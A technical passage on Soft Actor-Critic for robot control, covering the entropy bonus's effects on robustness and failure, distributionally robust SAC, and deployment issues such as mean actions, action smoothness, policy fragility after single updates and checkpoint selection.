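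The second result covers changes to the dynamics, such as a wet floor. The opponent replaces the transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ with others, $\tilde p$. To get the guarantee for a reward $r$, one has to train on a more pessimistic reward:

$$\bar r = \tfrac{1}{T}\log r(s,a) + \mathcal{H}[s'|s,a]$$

The last term is the entropy of the next state, which is constant if the dynamics are equally noisy everywhere. Writing $J$ for the soft return, the theorem is

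$$\min_{\tilde p}\, J(\pi;\tilde p, r) \;\ge\; \exp\left(J(\pi; p,\bar r) + \log T\right)$$

The opponent can choose any dynamics that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log\iint \frac{p(s'|s_t,a')}{\tilde p(s'|s_t,a')}\,da'\,ds'\right] \le \epsilon$$

The ratio is large where the opponent makes a common outcome rare. Because $\epsilon$ limits the average over an episode, the opponent can make large changes in a few states or small changes in many.

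The printed inequality seems to lack a constant. Suppose an episode has one step, one possible next state and two actions that each earn 1 point. A policy that chooses between them with equal probability has a soft return of 1.69 under any dynamics, but the right-hand side is 2. The proof replaces the limit on the opponent with a penalty and omits a $-\epsilon$ term from the exponent. With that term restored, the bound holds for the ordinary return. For a fixed budget, the correction doesn't change which policy has the best bound, but it divides the guaranteed return by $e^\epsilon$.

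### Which disturbances the theorem covers

Eysenbach and Levine work out the permitted set for a system with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise. The opponent may shift the next state by an amount that grows with the square root of the budget, but it must also make the dynamics noisier, because the penalty for a shift with unchanged noise would be infinite. *Maximum entropy RL (provably) solves some robust RL problems* (Eysenbach, 2021), a summary for a wider audience, leaves out this condition and describes the set as all shifts below a certain size. The condition matters for the balancing robot because a heavier battery changes how it moves without making its motion more random.

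The budget $\epsilon$ depends on the policy's entropy. For discrete actions, Eysenbach and Levine proved that $\epsilon$ is at least $T$ times the average entropy, so a higher temperature should protect against larger changes in the dynamics. They conclude that SAC's entropy target, which the automatic temperature adjustment enforces, also sets a minimum size for the permitted set. This conclusion doesn't extend to a real-valued torque, where the usual target of -1 would make the minimum $-T$, which guarantees nothing. For changes to the reward, their appendix shows that a higher temperature makes the set smaller if the reward function is fixed, which is the opposite relation.

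The theorem also doesn't apply to the reward that SAC was trained on. It uses the logarithm of the reward, which is undefined when the balancing robot earns zero after a fall. Suppose the designer changes that zero to 0.01 and each episode runs for 1,000 steps. The pessimistic reward for lying on the floor is then only 0.0046 points per step lower than for standing. At temperature 1, the entropy bonus is 1.69 points per step higher for completely random torques than for balancing at the usual target entropy. If the noise is the same everywhere, the policy with the best guarantee would let the robot fall.

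Even where it applies, the theorem limits only the loss of return, so it can't guarantee that the tilt stays under 20 degrees. It also assumes that the controller samples its actions. A controller that runs the policy's mean action has no lower limit on its entropy, and the bound drops to zero. Eysenbach and Levine add that maximum-entropy learning may not be robust to the sets used in other work on robust control.

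### Moved holes and new obstacles

The experiments give more support to the practical claim than the theorem does. In one, Eysenbach and Levine used maximum-entropy and standard reinforcement learning to train a simulated robot arm to put a peg in a hole, then searched for the hole position where each policy did worst. When the hole could shift by up to 1 cm, both policies always succeeded. When it could shift by up to 2 cm, the maximum-entropy policy succeeded in 95 per cent of trials and the standard policy almost never did, according to Eysenbach. Both failed with larger shifts.

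In another test, an arm had to push a puck to a goal after the experimenters put three blocks in its usual path. SAC had learned many routes and often got around the blocks, whereas the standard policy had learned one route and almost always hit them. Both policies came from the same code, with a temperature of 0.01 for SAC and 0.00001 for the standard version, so the entropy term is the likely cause. The useful temperature varied a lot between tasks, however, and was 10 for pressing a button.

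Eysenbach and Levine also tested policies trained at several temperatures by knocking the puck out of place after 20 steps. All of them did well without the disturbance, but only the one trained at the highest temperature coped with large displacements. They stress that robustness requires a relatively large temperature. On robots whose masses had changed since training, maximum-entropy learning with a high temperature did at least as well over five random seeds as two methods that train against an opponent.

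In a navigation task with penalized regions near the start, SAC kept its entropy low while passing them and raised it afterwards, and it often avoided a new obstacle later on the route. A standard policy with constant Gaussian noise could also get around the obstacle, but not without sometimes entering the penalized regions.

Eysenbach and Levine also tested policies on four simulated control tasks, but this is weaker evidence. They scored each policy under the worst reward in the set from their first result, and only maximum-entropy learning did well. That worst reward is $r - \log\pi$, so the test measured reward plus entropy, which SAC maximises in training and the standard method does not.

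### A choice between a narrow success and a certain failure

Zhang and colleagues built a problem in which an agent takes two actions, each a number between -1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad state. In the good state, actions between -0.1 and 0.1, a tenth of the range, earn 1 point and all others earn -20. In the bad state, every action earns -1. The best policy is to go to the good state and choose an action between -0.1 and 0.1.

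SAC also counts the entropy of the second action. In the bad state, the action makes no difference, so the policy can draw from the full range and has an entropy of 0.69. In the good state, it has to stay within a band 0.2 wide, where its entropy is at most -1.61. At temperature $\alpha$, the soft values are

$$V_{\text{good}} = \alpha\log\left(0.2\,e^{1/\alpha} + 1.8\,e^{-20/\alpha}\right) \approx 1 - 1.61\alpha$$

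$$V_{\text{bad}} = \alpha\log\left(2\,e^{-1/\alpha}\right) = -1 + 0.69\alpha$$

At temperature 1, these are -0.61 and -0.31, so the bad state has the higher soft value. The good state is worth 2 points more in reward but 2.3 units less in entropy. The two values are equal when $\alpha\log 10 = 2$, at a temperature of about 0.87:

| Temperature | Soft value of good state | Soft value of bad state | Ideal probability of choosing the good state |
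|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.61 | -0.31 | 43% |
| 0.87 | -0.40 | -0.40 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | -0.65 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | -0.86 | over 99.9% |

The last column assumes that the policy matches the Boltzmann distribution exactly and uses the discount factor of 0.99 from Zhang and colleagues. Their trained SAC policy did much worse than the 43 per cent in the first row. It centred its first action on the middle of the wrong half and sent almost every attempt to the bad state, while PPO learned to choose the good one.

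One reason is that SAC's Gaussian can't fill the narrow band evenly. It has to stay well inside the band to avoid the reward of -20, which lowers its entropy further. Yet with the mean and standard deviation SAC had learned in the good state, more than 99.9 per cent of its actions there would have earned the point.

The effect gets stronger with more motors. If each of $d$ motors has to stay within a tenth of its range, the preference flips at a temperature of $0.87/d$. That is 0.29 for three motors and 0.145 for six, so a temperature of 0.2 would be low enough for three motors but too high for six.

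### The general construction

Zhang and colleagues then proved that one can add such a trap to almost any problem. Their construction changes what SAC prefers in a chosen state $s$ but leaves the ordinary optimal policy as it was:

1. Choose any distribution over the actions in $s$, however bad, as the policy that SAC should prefer.
2. Insert an extra state, here called a gate, between $s$ and each state that can follow it.
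3. At each gate, let one range of actions lead on to the original next state and let all others end the episode.
4. Add a small reward for passing through, to make up for the discount on the extra step.
5. Adjust the width of the passing range and the reward for ending the episode until each gate has the soft value that makes SAC prefer the chosen distribution.

The method works because only soft values depend on the width of the passing range. An ordinary learner picks the best action at the gate, and it doesn't matter how many other actions are equally good. For SAC, the soft value of the gate is

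$$V_{\text{gate}} = \alpha\log\left(|A_1|\,e^{Q_1/\alpha} + |A_2|\,e^{Q_2/\alpha}\right)$$

where $|A_1|$ and $|A_2|$ are the widths of the passing and ending ranges, and $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are their Q-values. If ending the episode is worth very little, narrowing the passing range from 1 to 0.0067 at temperature 1 lowers the soft value by 5 points. Wide gates in front of bad states and narrow gates in front of good ones can therefore reverse SAC's preferences.

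The change doesn't have to spread to earlier states. For any distribution $\pi$ and any value $v$, the Q-values $\alpha\log\pi(a|s) + v$ make $\pi$ the soft-optimal policy in state $s$ and give $s$ the soft value $v$. Setting $v$ to the old soft value therefore changes the policy in $s$ without affecting any other original state. Repeating this in every state gives the soft-optimal policy the lowest return that was possible in the original problem, while the best ordinary policy keeps its original return.

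The theorem concerns the exact solution of SAC's objective, so better exploration or a perfect critic wouldn't help. The gates can separate two actions only if the actions lead to different next states, as different motor torques usually do. But the theorem shows only that such problems exist, and experiments are needed to measure how often they occur in real control tasks.

### Six tasks with SAC and PPO

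Zhang and colleagues trained SAC and PPO on six simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. SAC did worse than PPO on three:

- **Vehicle:** a car has to follow a curved track at high speed, using steering and throttle.
- **Quadrotor:** a drone has to follow a simple path by setting the speed of each of its four rotors.
- **Quadruped:** a small walking robot has to coordinate eight joints.

SAC did better on the other three tasks: Acrobot (a two-link arm has to swing up and stay upright), Obstacle2D (the goal lies behind a wall), and Hopper. In Obstacle2D, PPO got stuck in front of the wall because moving towards it earned an immediate reward, while SAC's entropy bonus led it to the ends of the wall.

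The clearest contrast comes from a drone. SAC quickly learned to fly it when Zhang and colleagues fixed the thrust of two rotors, but always failed when it had to control all four, a task PPO learned. This fits the calculation with several motors, but the four-rotor task differs in more than the number of motors, since the drone is also less stable.

SAC and PPO differ in much more than entropy, so their scores alone can't show what caused the failures. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a second set of critics on SAC's data, leaving entropy out of the targets. In one state where the car was about to leave the track, the ordinary soft critic favoured an action that took it further off course. The critic without entropy favoured braking and steering back, close to what PPO did. On Hopper, the soft critic also favoured a riskier action, leaning forward, but this eventually led to higher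 rewards.

They then tested a variant called SAC-AdaEnt. For each state, it samples several actions and compares the values from the two kinds of critic. If they differ too much, the actor uses the critic without entropy. It still gets a bonus for the entropy of its current action, but no longer for the entropy it expects later. The following average returns, with standard deviations, compare it with SAC at a fixed temperature of 0.2 and with automatic adjustment:

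| Task | SAC, fixed temperature | SAC, automatic temperature | SAC-AdaEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | -2,004 ± 868 | -1,552 ± 637 | -1,250 ± 725 |
| Quadrotor | -475 ± 245 | -667 ± 233 | -248 ± 45 |
| Hopper | 3,484 ± 324 | 2,572 ± 901 | 3,285 ± 958 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the variant mostly corrected SAC's behaviour on the first two tasks. In their examples, the car braked and returned to the track, and the drone climbed back to its path. The returns are stronger evidence of this for the drone, whose average penalty fell by almost half and varied much less. The car's gain over automatic adjustment is less than half a standard deviation, which is weak evidence with five seeds.

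The same change also improved soft Q-learning, an older maximum-entropy method, on both tasks, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to SAC's design. With the change, soft Q-learning performed about as well as SAC at a fixed temperature on the car task, but remained far worse on the drone task.

Zhang and colleagues don't propose SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, because comparing the critics properly would require values across the whole range of actions. Another weakness is that SAC-AdaEnt compares the critics using the cosine similarity of their two lists of values, which is close to 1 whenever all the values are large. If one critic rates two torques at 80 and 79 and the other rates them at 79 and 80, the similarity is 0.9999, even though the critics disagree about which torque is better.

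### Where the entropy bonus helps and where it misleads

The two sets of results are compatible because in both, the entropy bonus lowers the value of states that demand precise actions. This can be useful for the balancing robot. At a lean of 18 degrees, only a narrow range of torques prevents a fall, so the bonus favors staying closer to upright, where an error does less harm. The bonus steers SAC toward the wrong behavior when the only good route requires precision and the policy's actions no longer matter after it has failed.

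The need for precise actions isn't enough to cause the problem by itself. Putting a peg in a hole also takes precision, and SAC did well at it even when the hole had moved. But an arm that misses can usually try again, with up to 200 steps per episode and 100 points for success, while a car that turns too late at high speed may be unable to recover. The tasks most at risk are therefore those with fast, unstable dynamics and irreversible errors, where a failure is also most likely to damage the machine.

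Lowering the temperature limits how much reward SAC can give up for entropy. A soft-optimal policy has at least as high a soft return as any other, so the reward it gives up can't exceed $\alpha$ times the entropy it gains. In the example with two decisions, SAC prefers the bad state only if the difference in reward is less than $2.3\alpha$. At a temperature of 0.2, that threshold is 0.46, so the bad state would have to earn more than 0.54 points instead of -1.

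The temperature at which falling becomes more rewarding than balancing also depends on how the designer treats failure. Suppose the balancing robot needs an average entropy of -1 to stay up. If the episode continues after a fall, the robot can lie on the floor and apply random torques for an entropy of 0.69 at every step. This beats balancing at any temperature above 0.59. If the episode ends with the fall, this threshold rises to 1. A larger penalty for falling would raise it further.

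Adjusting the temperature automatically would fix the example with two decisions, at least for an exactly soft-optimal policy. The average entropy there stays above the usual target of -1, so SAC would keep lowering the temperature until the policy favored the good state. On the harder tasks, automatic adjustment seems to have helped with the car, but the drone did worse than at a fixed temperature of 0.2, and SAC still didn't overtake PPO. A single temperature applies to every state, so it can't be high where varied actions are harmless and low where precision is essential. Lowering it everywhere also loses some of the robustness that Eysenbach and Levine found at high temperatures.

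### Training for a chosen set of disturbances

If the designer knows roughly how conditions might change, the algorithm can train for those changes directly. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, developed a *distributionally robust* version of SAC, which plans for the worst transition probabilities within a set distance of the normal ones. It learns from fixed data, without trying its own actions. The soft Bellman backup becomes

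$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[r] + \gamma \min_{p:\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0)\,\le\,\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\left[V(s')\right]$$

where $p_0$ is the normal distribution of the next state and the designer chooses the radius $\delta$. Suppose a certain torque makes the wheels slip 2 per cent of the time. A slip leads to a fall, worth 0, and otherwise the next state is worth 80. Ordinary SAC averages these to 78.4. With $\delta = 0.01$, the worst permitted probability of a slip is about 4.3 per cent, which lowers the average to 76.6. The critic therefore penalises torques that risk a fall more heavily than safe ones.

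Searching through all permitted distributions would be impossible, so Cui and colleagues use an equivalent formula with one unknown number $\beta$:

$$\max_{\beta\ge 0}\left\{-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p_0}\left[e^{-V(s')/\beta}\right] - \beta\delta\right\}$$

The average inside the logarithm requires several possible next states for the same state and action, but the data usually contain only one. A generative model trained on the data supplies the others. Another network predicts $\beta$ for every state and action at once. Using this network took less than 2 per cent of the training time needed to solve for each $\beta$ separately and gave similar robustness.

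Cui and colleagues proved that the idealised procedure converges to the policy with the highest worst-case soft value. Like the original SAC theorem, the proof assumes a finite set of actions, so it doesn't cover continuous actions such as real-valued torques.

The DR-SAC paper compares DR-SAC with ordinary SAC on five simulated tasks. Both were trained on fixed data and then tested under changed conditions. When the length of a pendulum changed by 20 per cent, DR-SAC scored 35 per cent higher than SAC. On a moon-landing task with a 20 per cent change in engine power, it averaged 240 points, while every other method fell below 180. When engine power dropped by 30 per cent, it scored 9.8 times as much as SAC. This was the most favourable result, and the ratio is so large partly because SAC had almost stopped working. On HalfCheetah, when a joint's damping changed by up to 50 per cent, the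 difference was only about 6 per cent, with DR-SAC staying above 6,300 and SAC falling below 5,950. Training DR-SAC took at most 2.6 times as long as training SAC.

These results also show how little protection the entropy term can give by itself, since ordinary SAC had one too. However, the scores are averages over 50 episodes, so they don't show how often the lander crashed. The tests show that DR-SAC can help in practice, but they don't test its worst-case guarantee, because Cui and colleagues didn't choose the changes to lie within the set that the method is designed to handle.

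The permitted set includes dynamics that make a known outcome more likely, but not dynamics that add an outcome with zero probability under the normal dynamics, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence would be infinite. If the data contain no wheel slips and the generative model never produces one, DR-SAC can't make the policy robust to them at any radius.

DR-SAC also keeps SAC's entropy bonus, so it can fail in the way Zhang and colleagues described. In their two-decision example, each action has one certain result. With an exact model of those dynamics, the permitted set contains no alternatives, so DR-SAC would compute the same soft values as SAC, -0.61 and -0.31. At temperature 1, it would also give a higher value to the state where every action fails.

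## From the training policy to the running controller

During training, SAC samples every torque at random from the policy's distribution. Afterwards, engineers usually switch the randomness off and run the mean action, $\tanh(\mu)$. They also have to choose which set of network weights to run, because each training update produces a slightly different set. SAC's objective doesn't determine either choice, but both affect how safely the robot runs.

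### What the critic rated

SAC's critic estimates the return if the robot applies a given torque once and then samples every later torque from the policy. No network in SAC estimates the return of a controller that uses the mean at every step. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) makes the same distinction for policies that play video games. Sampling evaluates the trained policy, while always taking the most probable action evaluates a different one, and the two agree only if the action distribution is sharply peaked. Test software labeled deterministic may still sample at every step, so one has to check the code.

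Replacing sampled actions with the policy's mean usually raises the return. If Q is quadratic around the best torque and the policy has its ideal width, a sampled torque is worth $\alpha/2$ less per motor, on average, than the best torque. At a temperature of $\alpha = 0.2$, using the mean for one step gains 0.1 points per motor.

The randomness can also help. Suppose the robot's gearbox sticks unless the torque exceeds 0.1, and near upright the policy has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.09. In training, about 29 per cent of the draws are strong enough to start the wheels in the right direction. If the controller always uses the mean, the torque near upright is too weak to start them, so the robot leans further until the mean exceeds 0.1. Haarnoja and colleagues recommend the mean action for best performance, but note that it isn't in general the action with the highest expected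 return.

With several motors, SAC has also hardly ever tried actions close to the mean. Each motor's draw has a 38 per cent chance of landing within half a standard deviation of its mean. The chance that all the draws land that close is about 1 in 300 for six motors and about one in a trillion for 29. The critic therefore has to infer the mean action's value from draws scattered around it. This is easier than extrapolating to torques far from any data, but the estimate can be wrong if the mean action's value is unlike that of the actions around it.

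### An obstacle with a way past on either side

Suppose the car that can pass an obstacle on either side has to steer to -0.5 (left) or 0.5 (right), and the two equal peaks of its Boltzmann distribution $p$ each have a standard deviation of 0.1. The policy step picks the Gaussian $\pi$ with the smallest divergence from $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\pi(a) - \log p(a)\right]$$

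The divergence is averaged over actions sampled from the actor, so it rises sharply if the actor often steers straight ahead, where $p$ is tiny, but only a little if the actor ignores one of the two peaks. If we ignore the squashing, a Gaussian that covers only the left peak has a divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69. The best Gaussian centred on the obstacle has a standard deviation of 0.42 and a divergence of 3.3. SAC therefore tends to settle on one side. If the roles of $\pi$ and $p$ were reversed, the best Gaussian would be centred on the obstacle.

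A mild penalty for collisions can change this. Suppose the car hits the obstacle whenever it steers between -0.1 and 0.1. Drawing evenly from the full steering range leads to a collision 10 per cent of the time, but has 0.80 more units of entropy than drawing evenly from 0.1 to 1. At a temperature of 0.2, the extra entropy adds 0.16 points to the objective, so SAC favours the full range if the penalty for a collision is less than 1.6 points. The mean of this policy is zero, so a car that steers by the mean in operation would hit the obstacle every time, even though it missed nine times out of ten in training.

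Even a policy that has settled on a side in every state can have a weak spot. The actor's output changes continuously with the state, so if the car steers left from one position and right from another, the actor's mean action somewhere in between is to steer straight ahead.

Learning with two peaks is also harder for a deterministic actor. According to *Greedy Actor-Critic* (2018), it can switch back and forth between them during training, while a stochastic policy adjusts more smoothly. *Diffusion Actor-Critic* (2024) is an offline method whose policy can have several peaks. Instead of using the mean, it draws ten actions and runs the one its critics rate highest on average. This avoids actions between the peaks, but picking the highest of ten estimates favours actions that the critics overrate.

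### What squashing does to the most probable action

The tanh function moves the peak of the distribution as well as limiting the torque. For a Gaussian with mean 0, the log-density of the torque $a=\tanh(u)$ is, up to a constant,

$$-\frac{u^2}{2\sigma^2} + 2\log\cosh u \;\approx\; u^2\left(1-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\right) \quad\text{near } u=0$$

The first term comes from the Gaussian and the second from the squashing. When $\sigma$ exceeds $1/\sqrt2$, about 0.71, the bracket turns positive and the density has a dip at zero, so the "mean action" of zero is less likely than the torques around it. At $\sigma=1$, the density has peaks near torques of -0.96 and 0.96, where it is almost twice as high as at zero.

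For other values of $\mu$, the peak moves towards the nearer limit. For $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the average torque is 0.69, the usual mean action $\tanh(\mu)$ is 0.76 and the most probable torque is 0.90. The usual mean action is actually the median torque, with half of the draws on either side.

In *Rethinking Soft Actor-Critic in High-Dimensional Action Spaces*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that SAC should run the most probable torque instead, and find it by calculating the density at about 5,000 points across the range. They call the change in shape a distribution shift, which is unrelated to the replay buffer. They tested the correction on a simulated humanoid with 61 action dimensions, 19 for the body and 21 for each hand. The four tasks were lifting a barbell, turning two cubes in its hands, and an easier and a harder version of moving items between shelves. With five seeds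 per task and up to 10 million steps, the corrected version earned higher rewards on all four, though the paper shows the size of the gains only in plots. Chen and colleagues also report faster learning, but they describe the correction as a change at inference, so the plots may show better test actions rather than better networks.

The most probable torque need not be the best. It would have the highest Q-value if the actor matched the Boltzmann distribution exactly, which is an argument for the correction, but a squashed Gaussian can have peaks that Q lacks. In a state where every torque is equally good, the squashed Gaussian with the most entropy has a standard deviation of about 0.87 before squashing, and its density peaks near torques of -0.87 and 0.87. The corrected controller would run the motor at almost full power for no reason. If $\mu$ then moved slightly across zero, the torque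 would jump from nearly full backwards to nearly full forwards.

The correction is small at a standard deviation of 0.09, which is typical of the usual entropy target. For $\mu=0.5$, it changes the torque from 0.462 to 0.468. It is large only where the distribution is wide, and in theory the exact torque matters least in those states. The reported gains are therefore somewhat surprising, and an independent test would be useful.

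### Why the commands are jerky

A controller that alternates between torques of 0.5 and -0.5 every fiftieth of a second may barely tilt the balancing robot. Unless the designer penalises effort, this controller earns the same point per step as one that applies almost no torque. Even an effort penalty doesn't compare consecutive commands. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the standard formulation doesn't account for smoothness. On real machines, rapid oscillation raises power consumption, overheats motors and can break hardware.

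To show that complex dynamics aren't the cause of the oscillation, Mysore and colleagues built a task in which the action moves a point along a line towards a goal. The ideal action equals the remaining distance, but the algorithms they tested learned to push almost as hard as possible in one direction or the other, so the point oscillated around the goal.

Running the mean action removes the jerkiness that comes from random draws, but not the kind that comes from a steep policy. If $\mu$ changes sharply with the lean, even a small wobble or some sensor noise makes the torque swing. Mysore and colleagues' method, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), penalises this directly in the actor's objective:

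$$J_{\text{CAPS}} = J - \lambda_T\,\lVert\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\rVert - \lambda_S\,\lVert\pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\rVert$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the deterministic action. The *temporal* term compares the actions in two consecutive states. If the torque drops from 0.4 to 0.1 as the lean shrinks from 5 to 4 degrees, the temporal penalty is $0.3\lambda_T$. The *spatial* term compares the action in $s_t$ with the action in $\bar s_t$, a copy of $s_t$ with a small disturbance that represents sensor noise and modelling errors.

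Mysore and colleagues trained 11 agents per setting. Their jerkiness score multiplies each frequency in the command signal by its strength and averages the results, so rapid oscillation scores high. The results for SAC were:

| Task | Return, SAC | Return, SAC with CAPS | Jerkiness, SAC | Jerkiness, SAC with CAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | -140 ± 8 | -166 ± 9 | 9.3 | 4.9 |
| Lunar lander | 278 ± 11 | 282 ± 4 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
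| Reacher (arm) | -6.0 ± 0.5 | -6.3 ± 3.7 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Ant | 3,366 ± 1,522 | 4,209 ± 1,367 | 6.5 | 6.1 |

CAPS nearly halved SAC's jerkiness on the pendulum but lowered its return somewhat, and the change on Ant was much smaller than the variation between agents. SAC had less room to improve than TD3, whose jerkiness score on the pendulum fell from 43.9 to 5.9. Mysore and colleagues suspect that stochastic policies become smoother because they explore more of the state and action spaces.

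The largest measured benefit comes from tests on a real drone, which used PPO instead of SAC. An earlier controller, trained with a reward designed for smoothness, drew 22.9 amperes. Ten CAPS controllers drew an average of 4.9, almost 80 per cent less, and all ten could fly. But their average tracking error was 9.3 degrees per second, compared with 5.2 for the earlier controller. The CAPS controllers were also trained with a different reward, so the penalty may not explain the whole reduction in current.

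A low-pass filter on the motor command delays the response, and the policy has never learned to control a robot with that delay. When Mysore and colleagues added filters to a trained policy on the simple goal task, two kinds caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control. Training with the filter in place is difficult too, because the filter's output depends on earlier commands. Unless the state includes those commands, it doesn't contain enough information to predict what happens next.

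*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that temporal smoothness is the property directly related to oscillation when there is no sensor noise. With noise, the policy also needs spatial smoothness. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) describes a trade-off between smoothness and expressiveness (the range of behaviours the network can represent). At a lean of 18 degrees, the balancing robot has to change its torque abruptly, and a strong penalty could make it react too slowly. Some methods therefore limit steepness only locally, so the policy can respond gently near upright and sharply near the tipping limit.

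### Smooth exploration

CAPS smooths the policy but not the noise that SAC adds while it learns. On a real robot, this noise can do damage during training. In *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020) used SAC's ordinary noise to train a robot neck moved by four tendons. They had to stop early because the rapid changes in command were wearing through the tendons.

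Their alternative, generalized state-dependent exploration (gSDE), makes the noise a function of the state:

$$a = \mu(s) + \theta_\epsilon\, z(s)$$

Here $z(s)$ are the features from the actor's last hidden layer, and $\theta_\epsilon$ is a random matrix that the algorithm redraws every $n$ steps. Between redraws, the same state always gets the same noise. If the current matrix adds 0.10 to the torque at a lean of 5 degrees, it might add 0.08 at 4 degrees, whereas independent draws could add 0.10 and then subtract 0.10. For a given state, the torque before squashing is still Gaussian over the possible matrices, so SAC can compute its log-probability as usual. With $n=1$, the method gives ordinary independent noise.

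Raffin and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise on four simulated robots, with ten runs each. They measured continuity cost, the mean squared change between consecutive actions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Redrawing the matrix every eight steps lowered the continuity cost during training by 15 to 33 per cent. The average return was slightly higher on three robots and slightly lower on HalfCheetah.

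Raffin and colleagues trained SAC on the neck for two hours with gSDE and for two hours with ordinary noise and a low-pass filter. The filtered version was about as precise but jittered almost twice as much (0.38 degrees per step, compared with 0.20 with gSDE). The figure for a conventional controller based on a physical model was 0.16. The smooth result isn't due to gSDE alone, since they also penalised changes in command in the reward and gave the policy its previous action as an input.

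### One update away from a fall

A smooth policy can still be fragile. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) took 600 policies from training runs of SAC, TD3 and PPO on simulated robots, with 20 seeds per algorithm and ten checkpoints (saved copies of the network weights) per seed. They made 1,000 updated copies of each policy, each by applying a single training update to the same starting weights with a different random batch. They then ran each copy for 1,000 steps from the same initial state. The simulator and the policies were deterministic, with SAC using its mean action, so any difference in return came from that one update.

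For many policies, some updates cut the return to less than half its most common value, and the share of such updates reached roughly 10 per cent. Policies with similar average returns differed widely in how often this happened. In one example, SAC had learned two gaits for the hopper. One was curved and sometimes faster but often failed after an update, while the other was upright, sometimes slower, and very stable.

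To see how the failures happen, Rahn and colleagues compared successful and failing TD3 runs that started from the same weights. The successful and failing robots collected rewards at almost the same rate until the failing one suddenly stumbled. The two-legged walker fell, which ended the episode, while HalfCheetah got stuck and only sometimes recovered. The failures therefore came from one wrong move, and most of an episode showed no sign of it coming.

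The effect of one more update matters even though a deployed controller normally gets none, because an engineer who stops training at an arbitrary step picks one of these neighbouring policies more or less at random. Deployment can also change the weights. Storing weights between -1 and 1 in 8 bits shifts each by up to 0.004, while a single update with SAC's usual settings typically shifts them by about 0.0003. Engineers should therefore test the rounded network itself. Rahn and colleagues suggest that a policy which tolerates updates may also tolerate other disturbances in operation, but they didn't test this.

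They found a way to make fragile policies more stable. Before accepting an update, their procedure simulates what further updates would do to the new policy, and it rejects the update if the worst outcomes have become too much worse. After forty gradient steps with this procedure, TD3 policies were less likely to fail after an update than after forty ordinary steps. But each update requires many simulated episodes, so the procedure can't be used on a physical robot. New networks trained to copy a policy's actions were, on average, about as fragile as the original.

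Fragility also depends on how the policy learned, as two papers show, though neither tested SAC. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, changed PPO so that its critic predicts a distribution of returns, and penalised distributions with extreme tails. On a two-legged walker, the standard deviation of the return after one update fell from 799 to 196, with a similar average return, but on HalfCheetah it rose from 265 to 413. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compared PPO with evolution strategies, which learn from the returns of randomly altered copies of a policy. Policies trained with evolution strategies tolerated weight changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO's policies did, depending on the definition of failure.

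### Choosing a checkpoint

Rahn and colleagues advise against just deploying the last policy of a training run. The learning curve is a poor guide for choosing a better one, because it often shows a running average over recent training episodes. As *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* points out, such an average doesn't describe any single checkpoint. With one update per step and episodes of 1,000 steps, an average over 100 episodes covers 100,000 different policies, all of which sampled their actions.

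Each candidate therefore needs its own test, with the action rule it will use in operation. The gentle policy for the balancing robot falls in one test out of a hundred, yet it averaged 993 points, while the vigorous policy, which never falls, averaged 990. In the worst five tests out of a hundred, the gentle policy averages 898 and the vigorous policy still scores 990. The average over a fixed share of the worst tests, called the *conditional value at risk*, shows this difference, and Rahn and colleagues used it to decide which updates to reject. It is easier to compare than the single worst score, which tends to drop as one runs more tests.

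Testing many checkpoints and keeping the best also tends to overstate the chosen checkpoint's score, as happens when taking the highest of several value estimates, so that checkpoint needs a second test on new episodes. A full test of its neighbourhood, with 1,000 updates and 1,000 steps for each, takes a million simulated steps, as many as Rahn and colleagues used to train SAC.

When Rahn and colleagues gradually blended the weights of two TD3 policies from the same run, the return almost never collapsed along the way, even if hundreds of thousands of updates separated the policies. It often collapsed when the policies came from different runs. An engineer can therefore look for a more stable policy by blending checkpoints from one run, but should not expect this to work with checkpoints from different runs.

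Differences between seeds are a separate problem. Haarnoja and colleagues describe SAC as very stable, with similar performance across seeds. Yet the 11 Ant policies that Mysore and colleagues trained with plain SAC had a standard deviation of 1,522 around an average of 3,366, so some runs must have ended far below that average. A published average over seeds describes the training method rather than the single policy that a robot runs. Reporting the worst seed and each seed's failure rate beside the average would show how much the choice of seed matters.

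## Training SAC to respect safety limits

Testing lets the designer reject a policy that falls too often, but it doesn't make training produce a safer one. A larger penalty for falling might, but the designer would have to guess its size. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets how much harm is acceptable, and the algorithm looks for a penalty that keeps harm within that limit.

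### A limit on expected cost

The standard formal model is the *constrained Markov decision process*, in which every step returns a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward. The aim is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le \bar C$$

For the balancing robot, the designer might assign a cost of 1 to every step in which the robot tilts more than 15 degrees, and allow up to 25 such steps in a 1,000-step episode.

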